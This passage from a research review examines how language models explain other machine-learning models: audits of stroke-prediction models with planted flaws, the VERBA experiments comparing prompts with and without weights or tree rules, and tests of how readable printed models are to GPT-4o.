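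Later models query better, though unevenly. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 19 language models 10 or 20 turns to work out hidden targets such as circuits, ciphers and physical systems. OpenAI's o3, the strongest overall, averaged over 70% accuracy on most of the easy targets and about 40% on most of the hard ones. All the models were weak at planning their queries.

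*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) used harder targets: 75 game-playing programs, the longest over 400 lines. An explainer watched a program play and then wrote code to imitate it. It could also write opponents to steer the program into revealing situations. Starting from a simple program, GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap to the target's behaviour, and the weakest of twelve language models closed 34%. The researchers tested four of the models with and without these opponents. The opponents clearly helped DeepSeek v4 Pro, helped GPT-5 slightly, and on average made no difference to two weaker models, one of which often submitted opponents that just stood still.

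The same study includes a rare direct comparison with access to internals. Rahmani and colleagues asked five language models to write programs that would beat a target, starting from the game's rules alone, from reconstructed code, or from the target's real source code. For every model, the reconstruction raised the win rate and the real code raised it further. The models that did worst with only the rules gained the most. The result suggests that readable code contains useful details that models miss through observation alone, although winning a game is not the same as explaining an opponent.

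### Auditing stroke models from their predictions

The most thorough test of explanation from queries uses models trained on real patients' data. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) uses data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The target models had 25 inputs, including age, blood pressure and neurological symptoms. Liu and Yang trained them on patients who enrolled up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing.

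For each of two outcomes (death within six months, and death or dependency at six months), they trained four kinds of model:

- a logistic regression, with curves for age, blood pressure and the delay since the stroke;
- an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs;
- gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees;
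- a neural network.

They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, which gave 32 models in all. If f(x) is a clean model's log-odds for patient x, the flawed copy computes

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

In the first copy, δ is −1 for a subgroup, such as women with hemianopia (loss of half the visual field), which would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The second copy reverses the effect of a known risk factor, using δ(x) = −2 × (f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". The formula subtracts the factor's effect twice because subtracting it once would only cancel it. In the third copy, δ is +1 or −1 above an arbitrary cut-off in age, blood pressure or delay.

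The explainer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its only tool ran Python calculations and returned the target model's log-odds for any inputs the explainer chose. The tool added the flaw to the output out of the explainer's sight, and Liu and Yang made sure error messages couldn't reveal this. They also fixed the judging rules before the first audit, and programs did all the judging. Each model went through three separate audits, which typically took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool.

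GPT-6 Astra had to supply a surrogate for each model, made of straight-line terms, products of two inputs, and hinges. A hinge such as 0.04 × max(age − 70, 0) adds nothing up to age 70 and 0.04 for each year above it. Liu and Yang scored each surrogate by its R², the share of the variation in the target model's log-odds that it reproduces. An analyst also fitted a standard surrogate to each model for comparison. The table also gives the number of problems GPT-6 Astra reported per audit.

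| Target model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Problems reported per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | about 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were more faithful but much longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. Although a program can check a formula that long, a doctor can't understand it at a glance. Camburu objected to writing out a network's full chain of functions for the same reason.

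When Liu and Yang loaded the weights into the tool for six audits of the two clean neural networks, the mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. In theory, we would expect a small gain when an explainer can query log-odds freely, and the result agrees with their earlier study of simulated patients. But two networks are not much evidence, and neither had a planted flaw, so we don't know whether the weights would have helped to find one. The answer format may also have hidden some of the benefit, because a sum of lines, hinges and products can't match a tanh network exactly, however well the explainer understands it.

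### Planted flaws and long lists of problems

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest of the reversals. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, they count as 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

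A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task also found all 24 flaws from queries alone. They knew the three kinds of flaw in advance and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but its prompt described the same three kinds of flaw, without mentioning that anyone had planted them. The experiment therefore did not test how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

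GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in total. Programs could check 1,089 of these against the target models, and 60% of those failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup generally had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 56%. A reported reversal had to hold on average across patients.

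Most of the 655 failed reports had some basis in the model. Liu and Yang re-examined them and found that 412 described something real that fell short of the 0.25 threshold, while another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average. They could not find the remaining 164, or 15% of all reports checked, in the model. They chose these categories after seeing the results, so the split is less trustworthy than the 60% figure. However, it fits the way the models work, since boosting machines and boosted trees make their predictions in steps and 81% of the reported problems were steps.

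GPT-6 Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it, so the order of the list helped when there was a serious flaw to find. But someone auditing a real model doesn't know whether it has such a flaw, and GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of those 21 audits, and in 11 it was not in the model at all. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report against the model before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

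### True of the model but not of patients

One flawed logistic regression predicts that stroke patients' risk of death drops abruptly after age 78. An explanation that reports this drop is faithful to the model, even though the drop is not true of real patients. Conversely, unconscious patients do fare worse, but an explanation that says so would be wrong about the boosted-tree model, because Liu and Yang reversed the effect of unconsciousness in it.

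The same choice arises in methods for scoring inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two ways of computing Shapley values, the scores that SHAP produces. It argues that the right one depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

Liu and Yang tested whether faithful explanations could also lead to medical discoveries. For each model, they asked GPT-6 Astra to list every relationship that doctors would not expect. The eight clean models yielded 601, excluding duplicates and well-known risk factors. A relationship counted as holding if, after adjusting for the other inputs, it was statistically significant and in the stated direction in the later patients.

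They applied the same test to three other lists. The first came from a regression scan that searched the training patients directly for the strongest candidates. The second contained the target models' own strongest interactions, identified with a standard statistic and no language model. The third contained random pairs of inputs. The last column covers only the relationships that also passed the test in the training patients.

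| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that passed in training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% of 103 |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% of 82 |
| Target models' strongest interactions | 348 | 10% | 23% of 79 |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% of 17 |

All 17 well-established relationships that Liu and Yang included as a control passed, so the test can detect real effects, though it may miss weak ones. GPT-6 Astra's 11% pass rate is not far above the rate for random pairs. It is also close to the 10% for the models' own strongest interactions, which suggests that the main problem was what the models had learned, not how GPT-6 Astra interpreted them. Only 103 of GPT-6 Astra's 601 relationships were statistically clear even in the patients the models had trained on. Seeing the weights would not have solved this, because the weights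 also contain the noise a model has learned.

GPT-6 Astra's confidence only weakly predicted which relationships held. In pairs of one relationship that held and one that didn't, it had assigned the higher probability to the one that held about 66% of the time. Checking the relationships against the training patients worked better and brought GPT-6 Astra level with the regression scan, but few of the remaining discoveries needed a language model. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's passed in both groups of patients, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

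## An experiment that added weights and tree rules to the prompt

In July 2025, Doda and colleagues compared prompts with and without the target model's weights or rules on real data, using three kinds of target model and four explainers. Adding the rules clearly improved the explanations of decision trees. Adding weights made almost no difference for logistic regressions, and the results for multilayer perceptrons were mixed.

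### Describing how two models differ

In the VERBA method, the explainer receives rows of data with the outputs of two target models and describes in words where the models disagree. Two diabetes classifiers, for example, can be equally accurate and still disagree about a fifth of patients, and a hospital choosing between them would want to know which patients those are.

The experiments used three public datasets. Blood has 784 donors and four inputs, such as the number of past donations, and the task is to predict who gave blood in March 2007. Diabetes has 768 patients, eight inputs and a yes-or-no diagnosis. Car has 1,728 cars, six inputs such as price and safety, and four possible ratings from unacceptable to very good. Doda and colleagues trained the models on most of the rows. They gave two-thirds of the remaining rows (about 150) to the explainer and kept the other third (75 to 78)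 for scoring.

The researchers needed pairs of models that were about equally accurate but behaved differently, so they trained one model and altered a copy of it. For a logistic regression, they multiplied each coefficient by 1 + ε, drawing a new random ε for each one, and adjusted the typical size of ε until the two models disagreed on the intended share of rows. They did the same to the weights and biases of the perceptrons, which had a single hidden layer. They changed the trees more, first drawing new training settings, which gave the second tree a different structure, and then multiplying its thresholds by random factors. They also paired altered copies with each other. The models in a pair differed in accuracy by at most 5% but disagreed on 15–20%, 20–25% or 25–30% of rows.

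The explainers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The basic prompt asked for numerical ranges and the most important features, and told the explainer not to quote individual rows. The longer prompt added the internals of both models: the weights and intercepts for a regression, the printed rules for a tree, or the architecture, weights and biases for a perceptron.

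The longer prompt kept the sample of rows, so the comparison tests whether weights and tree rules add anything to examples, not whether they can replace them. Doda and colleagues tried this prompt only on pairs of models that disagreed on 20–25% of rows. In another variant, they removed the name of the model type from the basic prompt. The scores hardly changed, so a name such as "decision tree" was evidently of little use on its own.

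### What a simulator can score without the description

The simulator was always Llama 3.3 70B. It received the description, the scoring rows and one model's outputs, and predicted the other model's output for every row. Then the two models swapped places. Call the models A and B, let D be the rows on which they disagree, and let S be the rows on which they give the same output. The three scores are

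mismatch accuracy = ½ · (correct predictions of A on D + correct predictions of B on D) / (number of rows in D)

match accuracy = ½ · (correct predictions of A on S + correct predictions of B on S) / (number of rows in S)

overall accuracy = (1 − d) · match accuracy + d · mismatch accuracy

where d is the share of all rows that are in D.

The simulator can achieve a high overall accuracy without using the description, because it can see the other model's outputs. If it just copies them, it gets every row in S right and every row in D wrong, which gives an overall score of 0.75 to 0.80 at 20–25% disagreement. In their abstract, Doda and colleagues highlight an overall accuracy of up to 0.80 for trees without internals, which is no better than copying can achieve. Across the three model types, only nine of the 36 overall scores without internals are above 0.80, and 14 are below 0.75, which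 is worse than copying would score.

Mismatch accuracy detects copying, since a simulator that only copies the other model's outputs scores zero on it. But a simulator can score 0.50 without using the description or the other model's outputs, by predicting diabetes from its own medical knowledge. It will usually be right about patients on whom the two models agree. When they disagree, its prediction matches one model and not the other, so it is right in exactly one of the two directions and its mismatch accuracy is 0.50. On Car, which has four ratings, the prediction may match neither model, so 0.50 is the most this strategy can score. High match accuracy with mismatch accuracy of about 0.50 therefore suggests that the simulator's predictions reflected what the models had in common but not how they differed.

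A similar problem appears in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which tested whether language models could predict how a hint in the prompt would affect a target model's answer. Without training for this task, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It matched 96.4% of the answers that stayed the same and 10.3% of those that changed.

Test design can remove some of these shortcuts. *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* (Malladi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) studied the same task as VERBA. Its simulator was given neither model's output and predicted only whether the two would agree. Half of the test rows were disagreements, so always giving the same answer scored 50%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) runs its simulator with and without explanations and reports only the improvement. VERBA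 has no run without explanations, which makes any single VERBA score hard to interpret but matters less when comparing two prompts that share the same simulator.

### Scores with and without internals

Each cell below gives the score without internals, then the score with them. All pairs are from the 20–25% level.

Decision trees:

| Dataset | Explainer | Overall | Mismatch | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
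| Blood | GPT-4o | 0.77 ± .09 → 0.88 ± .03 | 0.63 ± .12 → 0.73 ± .07 | 0.81 ± .13 → 0.92 ± .03 |
| Blood | Claude | 0.77 ± .04 → 0.86 ± .02 | 0.65 ± .08 → 0.70 ± .02 | 0.81 ± .05 → 0.91 ± .01 |
| Blood | Gemini | 0.83 ± .02 → 0.90 ± .05 | 0.70 ± .06 → 0.75 ± .12 | 0.86 ± .03 → 0.94 ± .03 |
| Blood | Llama | 0.80 ± .04 → 0.83 ± .02 | 0.55 ± .08 → 0.75 ± .03 | 0.86 ± .04 → 0.85 ± .02 |
| Diabetes | GPT-4o | 0.82 ± .02 → 0.91 ± .07 | 0.54 ± .07 → 0.77 ± .13 | 0.95 ± .03 → 0.98 ± .01 |
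| Diabetes | Claude | 0.81 ± .03 → 0.90 ± .07 | 0.50 ± .08 → 0.74 ± .15 | 0.96 ± .04 → 0.98 ± .01 |
| Diabetes | Gemini | 0.78 ± .05 → 0.91 ± .05 | 0.56 ± .08 → 0.82 ± .11 | 0.89 ± .08 → 0.94 ± .04 |
| Diabetes | Llama | 0.75 ± .05 → 0.89 ± .07 | 0.51 ± .03 → 0.75 ± .13 | 0.85 ± .06 → 0.96 ± .02 |
| Car | GPT-4o | 0.73 ± .02 → 0.85 ± .08 | 0.52 ± .04 → 0.70 ± .11 | 0.79 ± .05 → 0.89 ± .09 |
| Car | Claude | 0.74 ± .04 → 0.80 ± .09 | 0.57 ± .07 → 0.67 ± .06 | 0.78 ± .04 → 0.84 ± .09 |
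| Car | Gemini | 0.68 ± .07 → 0.85 ± .09 | 0.58 ± .13 → 0.66 ± .11 | 0.71 ± .09 → 0.89 ± .07 |
| Car | Llama | 0.67 ± .07 → 0.80 ± .08 | 0.58 ± .08 → 0.70 ± .13 | 0.69 ± .09 → 0.82 ± .08 |

With the rules, mismatch accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.15 on average, and overall accuracy rose by 0.10. (Doda and colleagues give relative gains in their text, so the "15%" they report for GPT-4o on Blood is the rise from 0.77 to 0.88.)

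Diabetes is the clearest case. Without the rules, mismatch accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.56, while match accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.96. A simulator could score about the same by predicting roughly who has diabetes, without any information about how the two trees differed. With the rules, mismatch accuracy rose to between 0.74 and 0.82. Match accuracy also rose, so the simulator was not simply departing from the other model's outputs more often.

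The Diabetes scores also imply more disagreement than the stated 20–25%. Putting GPT-4o's scores without internals into the formula for overall accuracy gives 0.82 = 0.95 − 0.41·d, so the disagreement rate d is about 0.32. The other explainers' scores give similar values. Copying would have scored only about 0.70 on these patients, so the 0.91 that GPT-4o reached with the rules beats copying by more than the stated rate suggests.

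Logistic regressions:

| Dataset | Explainer | Overall | Mismatch | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | GPT-4o | 0.74 ± .08 → 0.77 ± .07 | 0.70 ± .06 → 0.72 ± .08 | 0.75 ± .09 → 0.77 ± .10 |
| Blood | Claude | 0.79 ± .04 → 0.79 ± .04 | 0.67 ± .10 → 0.68 ± .12 | 0.81 ± .06 → 0.81 ± .07 |
| Blood | Gemini | 0.80 ± .04 → 0.81 ± .07 | 0.64 ± .13 → 0.66 ± .15 | 0.83 ± .03 → 0.84 ± .05 |
| Blood | Llama | 0.73 ± .15 → 0.75 ± .10 | 0.72 ± .11 → 0.72 ± .13 | 0.74 ± .16 → 0.76 ± .09 |
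| Diabetes | GPT-4o | 0.79 ± .08 → 0.81 ± .05 | 0.58 ± .15 → 0.58 ± .06 | 0.87 ± .05 → 0.90 ± .06 |
| Diabetes | Claude | 0.81 ± .04 → 0.80 ± .06 | 0.57 ± .04 → 0.56 ± .08 | 0.89 ± .04 → 0.89 ± .05 |
| Diabetes | Gemini | 0.79 ± .07 → 0.80 ± .08 | 0.61 ± .10 → 0.62 ± .11 | 0.86 ± .09 → 0.87 ± .10 |
| Diabetes | Llama | 0.71 ± .07 → 0.74 ± .04 | 0.55 ± .05 → 0.57 ± .06 | 0.78 ± .09 → 0.81 ± .05 |
| Car | GPT-4o | 0.75 ± .06 → 0.79 ± .07 | 0.54 ± .01 → 0.57 ± .05 | 0.82 ± .08 → 0.86 ± .10 |
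| Car | Claude | 0.75 ± .05 → 0.75 ± .06 | 0.49 ± .07 → 0.51 ± .10 | 0.84 ± .06 → 0.83 ± .06 |
| Car | Gemini | 0.71 ± .05 → 0.70 ± .08 | 0.56 ± .11 → 0.56 ± .10 | 0.77 ± .08 → 0.76 ± .07 |
| Car | Llama | 0.69 ± .06 → 0.69 ± .08 | 0.53 ± .05 → 0.53 ± .05 | 0.75 ± .10 → 0.75 ± .09 |

The average change here is 0.01, on both overall and mismatch accuracy. No single mismatch score moved by more than 0.03.

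Multilayer perceptrons:

| Dataset | Explainer | Overall | Mismatch | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | GPT-4o | 0.80 ± .03 → 0.81 ± .04 | 0.66 ± .10 → 0.65 ± .09 | 0.83 ± .04 → 0.85 ± .04 |
| Blood | Claude | 0.81 ± .04 → 0.81 ± .06 | 0.62 ± .09 → 0.65 ± .08 | 0.85 ± .04 → 0.84 ± .07 |
| Blood | Gemini | 0.82 ± .04 → 0.86 ± .03 | 0.66 ± .09 → 0.68 ± .08 | 0.86 ± .05 → 0.90 ± .02 |
| Blood | Llama | 0.82 ± .01 → 0.87 ± .02 | 0.62 ± .09 → 0.61 ± .02 | 0.87 ± .01 → 0.93 ± .01 |
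| Diabetes | GPT-4o | 0.81 ± .03 → 0.81 ± .04 | 0.55 ± .04 → 0.63 ± .02 | 0.90 ± .03 → 0.88 ± .05 |
| Diabetes | Claude | 0.82 ± .01 → 0.82 ± .01 | 0.57 ± .09 → 0.57 ± .04 | 0.90 ± .03 → 0.90 ± .02 |
| Diabetes | Gemini | 0.79 ± .02 → 0.80 ± .02 | 0.58 ± .07 → 0.62 ± .07 | 0.86 ± .01 → 0.86 ± .04 |
| Diabetes | Llama | 0.73 ± .05 → 0.81 ± .04 | 0.53 ± .07 → 0.60 ± .06 | 0.80 ± .10 → 0.87 ± .06 |
| Car | GPT-4o | 0.68 ± .05 → 0.63 ± .10 | 0.51 ± .10 → 0.63 ± .05 | 0.74 ± .05 → 0.64 ± .13 |
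| Car | Claude | 0.60 ± .08 → 0.62 ± .13 | 0.47 ± .15 → 0.61 ± .02 | 0.64 ± .08 → 0.65 ± .17 |
| Car | Gemini | 0.67 ± .07 → 0.71 ± .09 | 0.58 ± .13 → 0.70 ± .05 | 0.70 ± .06 → 0.71 ± .13 |
| Car | Llama | 0.62 ± .07 → 0.67 ± .11 | 0.52 ± .14 → 0.71 ± .09 | 0.64 ± .05 → 0.64 ± .13 |

Overall accuracy rose by 0.02 on average, and mismatch accuracy rose by 0.07. On Car, mismatch accuracy rose for all four explainers, but GPT-4o's overall score fell from 0.68 to 0.63. It gained 0.12 on the rows where the models disagreed but lost 0.10 on the rows where they agreed, and there were three to four times as many rows where they agreed. Every score for the Car perceptrons, with or without weights, is below the score copying would have achieved.

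The margins are wide, and Doda and colleagues don't define them or give the number of pairs behind each average. Each pair has only about 15 to 19 scoring rows on which its models disagree, so one more correct prediction raises its mismatch accuracy by about 0.03. The mismatch accuracy ranges with and without internals do not overlap in six of the 12 tree comparisons, including all four on Diabetes. They overlap in every regression comparison and in all but one of the perceptron comparisons. The consistent direction for trees is better evidence than any single row of the table, but it doesn't amount to 12 independent results, because the four explainers presumably described the same pairs.

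### Explaining a tree or copying it out

Doda and colleagues attribute the gains for trees to their explicit rules, which language models can follow and put into words. This fits the theory, since the printed rules give a tree's exact thresholds, which a sample shows only roughly. But the explainer may not have had to understand anything, because it could have copied the rules of both trees into its description for the simulator to apply row by row. The prompt barred the explainer from quoting rows from the sample, but not from quoting rules.

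A simple control would be to give the simulator the printed trees instead of the explainer's descriptions. If it scored as well with the trees, the explainer would have added nothing. VERBA doesn't include this control. Readers also can't check whether the explainer copied the rules, because the tree descriptions quoted in the paper come from prompts that left the rules out.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied a related problem in explanations of single answers. They call an explanation leaking if a simulator can work out the model's answer from it without seeing the question. Human explanations leak too, about 85% of them on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% on a set of sentence pairs. They don't consider leaking a fault in itself, but a simulator's success with a leaking explanation is little evidence of whether the reasons were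 good.

Their score starts with the effect of each explanation:

c = (1 if the simulator is right with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right from the question alone, otherwise 0)

They average c separately over the leaking and the non-leaking explanations, and then take the midpoint:

adjusted score = ½ · (average c for leaking explanations + average c for non-leaking explanations)

Adjusting for leakage can reverse the assessment of a model's explanations. For one model's explanations of the sentence pairs, simulation accuracy was 93.7%, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the simulator.

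A VERBA description can't leak answers in quite the same way, because one text has to cover every scoring row. A description that copies the tree comes close, though, because the tree gives the answer for any row. Separating leaking descriptions from non-leaking ones would not solve this, because a copied tree reveals either every answer or none, depending on whether the simulator can follow it.

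*From Numbers to Narratives* scores descriptions of model differences on completeness (how faithfully they cover the observed differences) and density (how much information they give for their length). A description that copied out two trees would be complete but not dense, unless the trees were tiny.

Explainers may also copy from samples. Malladi and colleagues found that descriptions written from only five samples predicted those five samples very well. They suspect that the explainer described each sample in turn instead of looking for a pattern. Like VERBA, they separately measure success on new rows, where such copying doesn't help.

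Whether copying is a problem depends on the purpose. For a hospital that wants to know what a small tree does, its rules in plain English may be enough. But copying matters for the wider question of whether internals help language models explain, because it would produce the same pattern across model types as real understanding. A copied tree needs only comparisons, a copied regression needs multiplication and addition, and a copied perceptron is impractical to work through by hand. VERBA's scores therefore can't distinguish a model that is easy to understand from one that is easy to run once copied.

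### Why regression weights added so little

Doda and colleagues suggest that adding the weights helped little for regressions because their decision boundaries are simple enough for the explainer to infer from the samples alone.

The scores without internals don't fit this well. If the explainers had already found the boundaries, their descriptions should have let the simulator tell the two regressions apart, but mismatch accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.72, which left plenty of room for improvement. About 150 labelled rows probably contain enough information for a fitting program to come close to a regression with four or eight inputs, but the explainers did not extract it, just as GPT-4o stopped learning from extra examples in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

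Another experiment by Doda and colleagues shows that explainers can find some differences between regressions from samples alone. They trained one Blood model on the original data and another on data with the sign reversed for a quarter of the values of a single input, the time since the last donation. For these regressions, mismatch accuracy was 0.88 with Claude's descriptions and 0.96 with Gemini's, though match accuracy was only 0.75 and 0.70. A difference that mostly concerns one input seems easy to describe. In the main experiment, the random factors spread the difference over all the coefficients, so the weights should have been most useful there, but they weren't.

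The units are another possible cause. Doda and colleagues rescaled the inputs, but the Blood prompt still labelled them as months. Claude's description of two Blood regressions gives a range of −90 to −65 for the time since the last donation, and Gemini's refers to values below −70 "months". Nobody could apply these ranges to a real donor, and an explainer's knowledge of blood donation doesn't help it interpret them.

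In the Blood dataset, the volume a donor has given is the number of donations times a fixed amount, so the two columns are identical after rescaling. Only the sum of their weights affects the output, but the random factors changed each weight separately. Two regressions could therefore have noticeably different weights for these inputs and still produce the same output as each other for every donor.

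Neither problem explains the whole pattern. The trees' inputs went through the same preprocessing, and printed rules helped anyway. The descriptions of Car models also use the original codes, such as 0 for a low price and 2 for high safety, yet regression weights helped no more on Car than on Blood. (Car regressions are harder in another respect, because four possible ratings usually require four sets of weights.)

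### The simulator as a bottleneck

Weights might also have improved the descriptions of regressions without improving the scores. Even if an explainer worked out an exact formula for each Diabetes model, Llama would have to do more than 600 multiplications, without tools, to predict one model's outputs for 77 patients with eight inputs each. It might well do no better than with a vaguer description. Tree rules require a few comparisons per patient. With Gemini's descriptions of the Diabetes trees, Llama scored 0.82 on mismatches and 0.94 on matches, so it could evidently apply a suitable description to a long list of patients.

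Other experiments help narrow down what might have overloaded the simulator. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) put up to 64 questions into one prompt. Accuracy held steady at first, then fell sharply, especially for the smallest of three Qwen models. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found no such effect with Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than Llama 3.3. They gave it labelled rows and asked it to label new ones in a single pass without tools. On a scale where 0 matches always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best conventional method, it scored 0.42 when it labelled all the new rows at once and 0.41 when it labelled a quarter of them at a time. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place made no difference either.

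Garnelo and Czarnecki randomly mixed the inputs of 31 datasets into anywhere from one column to the original number. Claude's accuracy fell as columns were added, while eight conventional methods held steady or improved. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. Yet when one of up to 60 columns contained the answers, Claude found that column and copied it almost without error. Claude struggled to combine columns, which a regression requires. However, it had to learn a rule from examples, whereas VERBA's simulator had to apply a rule stated in words. If the number of inputs were the main obstacle in VERBA, regression weights should have helped more on Blood, which has four inputs, than on Diabetes, which has eight. But the average gain in overall accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.02 on both.

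Doda and colleagues used a single simulator to compare the explainers on equal terms, but this means every score depends on Llama's abilities. Poché and colleagues found that the same explanations can affect simulators differently. Three of their four simulators gained slightly from explanations, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern. They also found that explanations with very different content could lead to the same accuracy. For a model that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Average simulation accuracy was 0.712 with both.

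Running the described rules in code would show whether Llama's arithmetic hid an improvement. Until someone does this, VERBA's regression result supports only the conclusion that the weights did not help these explainers write descriptions that Llama 3.3 could use.

### Perceptron weights were not entirely useless

Doda and colleagues attribute the small gains for perceptrons to the models' black-box nature, which is plausible but doesn't explain the Car results. Mismatch accuracy for the Car perceptrons rose by 0.14 on average when the prompt included the weights, slightly more than the 0.12 gain for the Car trees when it included their rules. Match accuracy dropped clearly only for GPT-4o's descriptions. The margins of error are too wide to conclude much about any one explainer, but mismatch accuracy rose for all four.

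The explainers may have found a clue that didn't require working through the network. The random factors changed the perceptrons' biases, and a larger bias on one of the four ratings makes a network more likely to choose that rating. An explainer could notice this by comparing two short lists of numbers. For the regressions, the researchers apparently changed only the coefficients and not the intercepts, so this clue may have been missing. Newer explainers may also learn more from a network's weights than these 2024 models did.

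A program can make use of weights that an explainer can't read. Malladi and colleagues' method, SLED, never shows the weights to the explainer. It starts from a random input s and uses the gradients of two classifiers, f1 and f2, to change s step by step so as to reduce

L = α · CE(f1(s), f2(s)) + β · distance(s, real inputs)

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two classifiers' predictions move apart. An α of −1 pushes s towards a disagreement, and an α of 1 towards an agreement. The second term keeps s close to ten real examples, and β rises to 10 whenever s moves too far from them. The explainer, usually GPT-4o, then describes the pattern in the resulting samples.

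A simulator using SLED's descriptions correctly predicted agreement or disagreement 72% of the time on new, real rows from ten tabular datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The target models were linear models and neural networks. On three text datasets, the simulator scored 67%, compared with 57% when the explainer worked from the classifiers' training data instead. Ten people who read SLED's descriptions scored 63.5%.

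SLED can't handle decision trees, because they have no gradients. Its results don't prove that the weights were necessary, because a search that only queries the two models could also look for inputs on which they disagree. Keeping the samples realistic mattered a great deal. When Malladi and colleagues dropped the term that did this, the gradients still produced samples on which the models agreed or disagreed, but simulation accuracy on the tabular datasets fell to about 52%.

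## Tests of whether a model's printed form can be understood on its own

In the VERBA experiment, tree rules helped and regression weights didn't. But every explainer also had a sample of data, and a second language model had to apply the explainer's description to dozens of rows at once. A more direct test is to give a language model only the printed model and ask one question about it. GPT-4o did about as well with linear regressions as with small decision trees. It did worse with longer printouts, and some of the printouts it understood best omitted part of the model.

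### Two hundred questions

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 questions to test this. For each one, they generated data from a known formula, fitted a model to the data and printed the model as text. They gave GPT-4o the text and the question, then marked its answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for numerical error. They used 43 questions for development and held back the other 157.

The table shows how much difficulty varied within each category. The percentages are pass rates on development questions, pooled over all the models in the study.

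| Category | Questions | An easier example | A harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter | 32 | Rank the top three inputs: 98% | Give the sign and size of an effect: 76% |
| Predicting an output | 43 | Predict for one given input: 90% | Predict with 12 inputs all contributing: 24% |
| Effect of a change | 32 | Effect of a large change in one input: 88% | Find where a flat effect starts to rise: 52% |
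| Working backwards from an output | 28 | Find the input, for a curved function: 52% | Find the input, for a linear function: 25% |
| Structure of the model | 28 | Find a decision boundary: 87% | Can it be computed in ten operations or fewer? 81% |
| Complicated functions | 37 | Predict from three joined line segments: 83% | Predict from a sine wave: 46% |

GPT-4o could usually name the important inputs, even when it couldn't combine them into a prediction. This matches the theoretical expectation that listing the inputs takes much less information and computation than working out the outputs.

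The 25% in the fourth row is for the question GPT-4o failed in the first section's example, which asked for the x0 that gives a desired output. The desired output is 8.50, which the paper says the model produces at x0 = 2.18. But the printed equation, y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01, gives only 6.51 there, and solving it for 8.50 gives x0 = 2.85. Either the published figure contains a mistake or the correct algebra would have counted as a wrong answer. On three held-out questions that also ask for an input to a linear function, the pass rate was 64%, so language models are probably better at solving for an input than the example suggests.

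Some of the other results are also hard to explain by how difficult the printouts are to read. On held-out questions, the pass rate for predicting from linear data was 29% with two to four inputs and 90% with seven to nine. Each group has only three questions, so one unusual question can change the pass rate a lot. The marking also takes some correct answers from the fitted model and others from the formula behind the data, so a reader can understand a printout perfectly and still fail because the model fitted the data badly.

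### Scores for different models

The overall scores average out much of this noise. Singh and colleagues compared 16 existing types of model with 467 new ones that coding agents had written. The agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrote a model's code to make it predict more accurately on 65 real datasets and to help GPT-4o answer more of the development questions. These are some of the scores on the held-out questions:

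| Model | Origin | Share of questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | existing | 0.69 |
| Decision tree with eight leaves, with its predictions smoothed | existing | 0.66 |
| Explainable boosting machine | existing | 0.49 |
| TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tables | existing | 0.17 |
| Decision tree with four leaves | agent-written | 0.71 |
| HingeEBM, printed as a linear equation | agent-written | 0.71 |
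| HingeGAM, printed as coefficients and short tables | agent-written | 0.78 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, printed as a short formula | agent-written | 0.80 |

Trees have no advantage over regressions here, unlike in VERBA. GPT-4o had only one calculation to do per question, so the result is consistent with the suspicion that the simulator's arithmetic made VERBA's regression weights look less useful than they were. The result doesn't confirm this, because the two experiments also differ in other ways.

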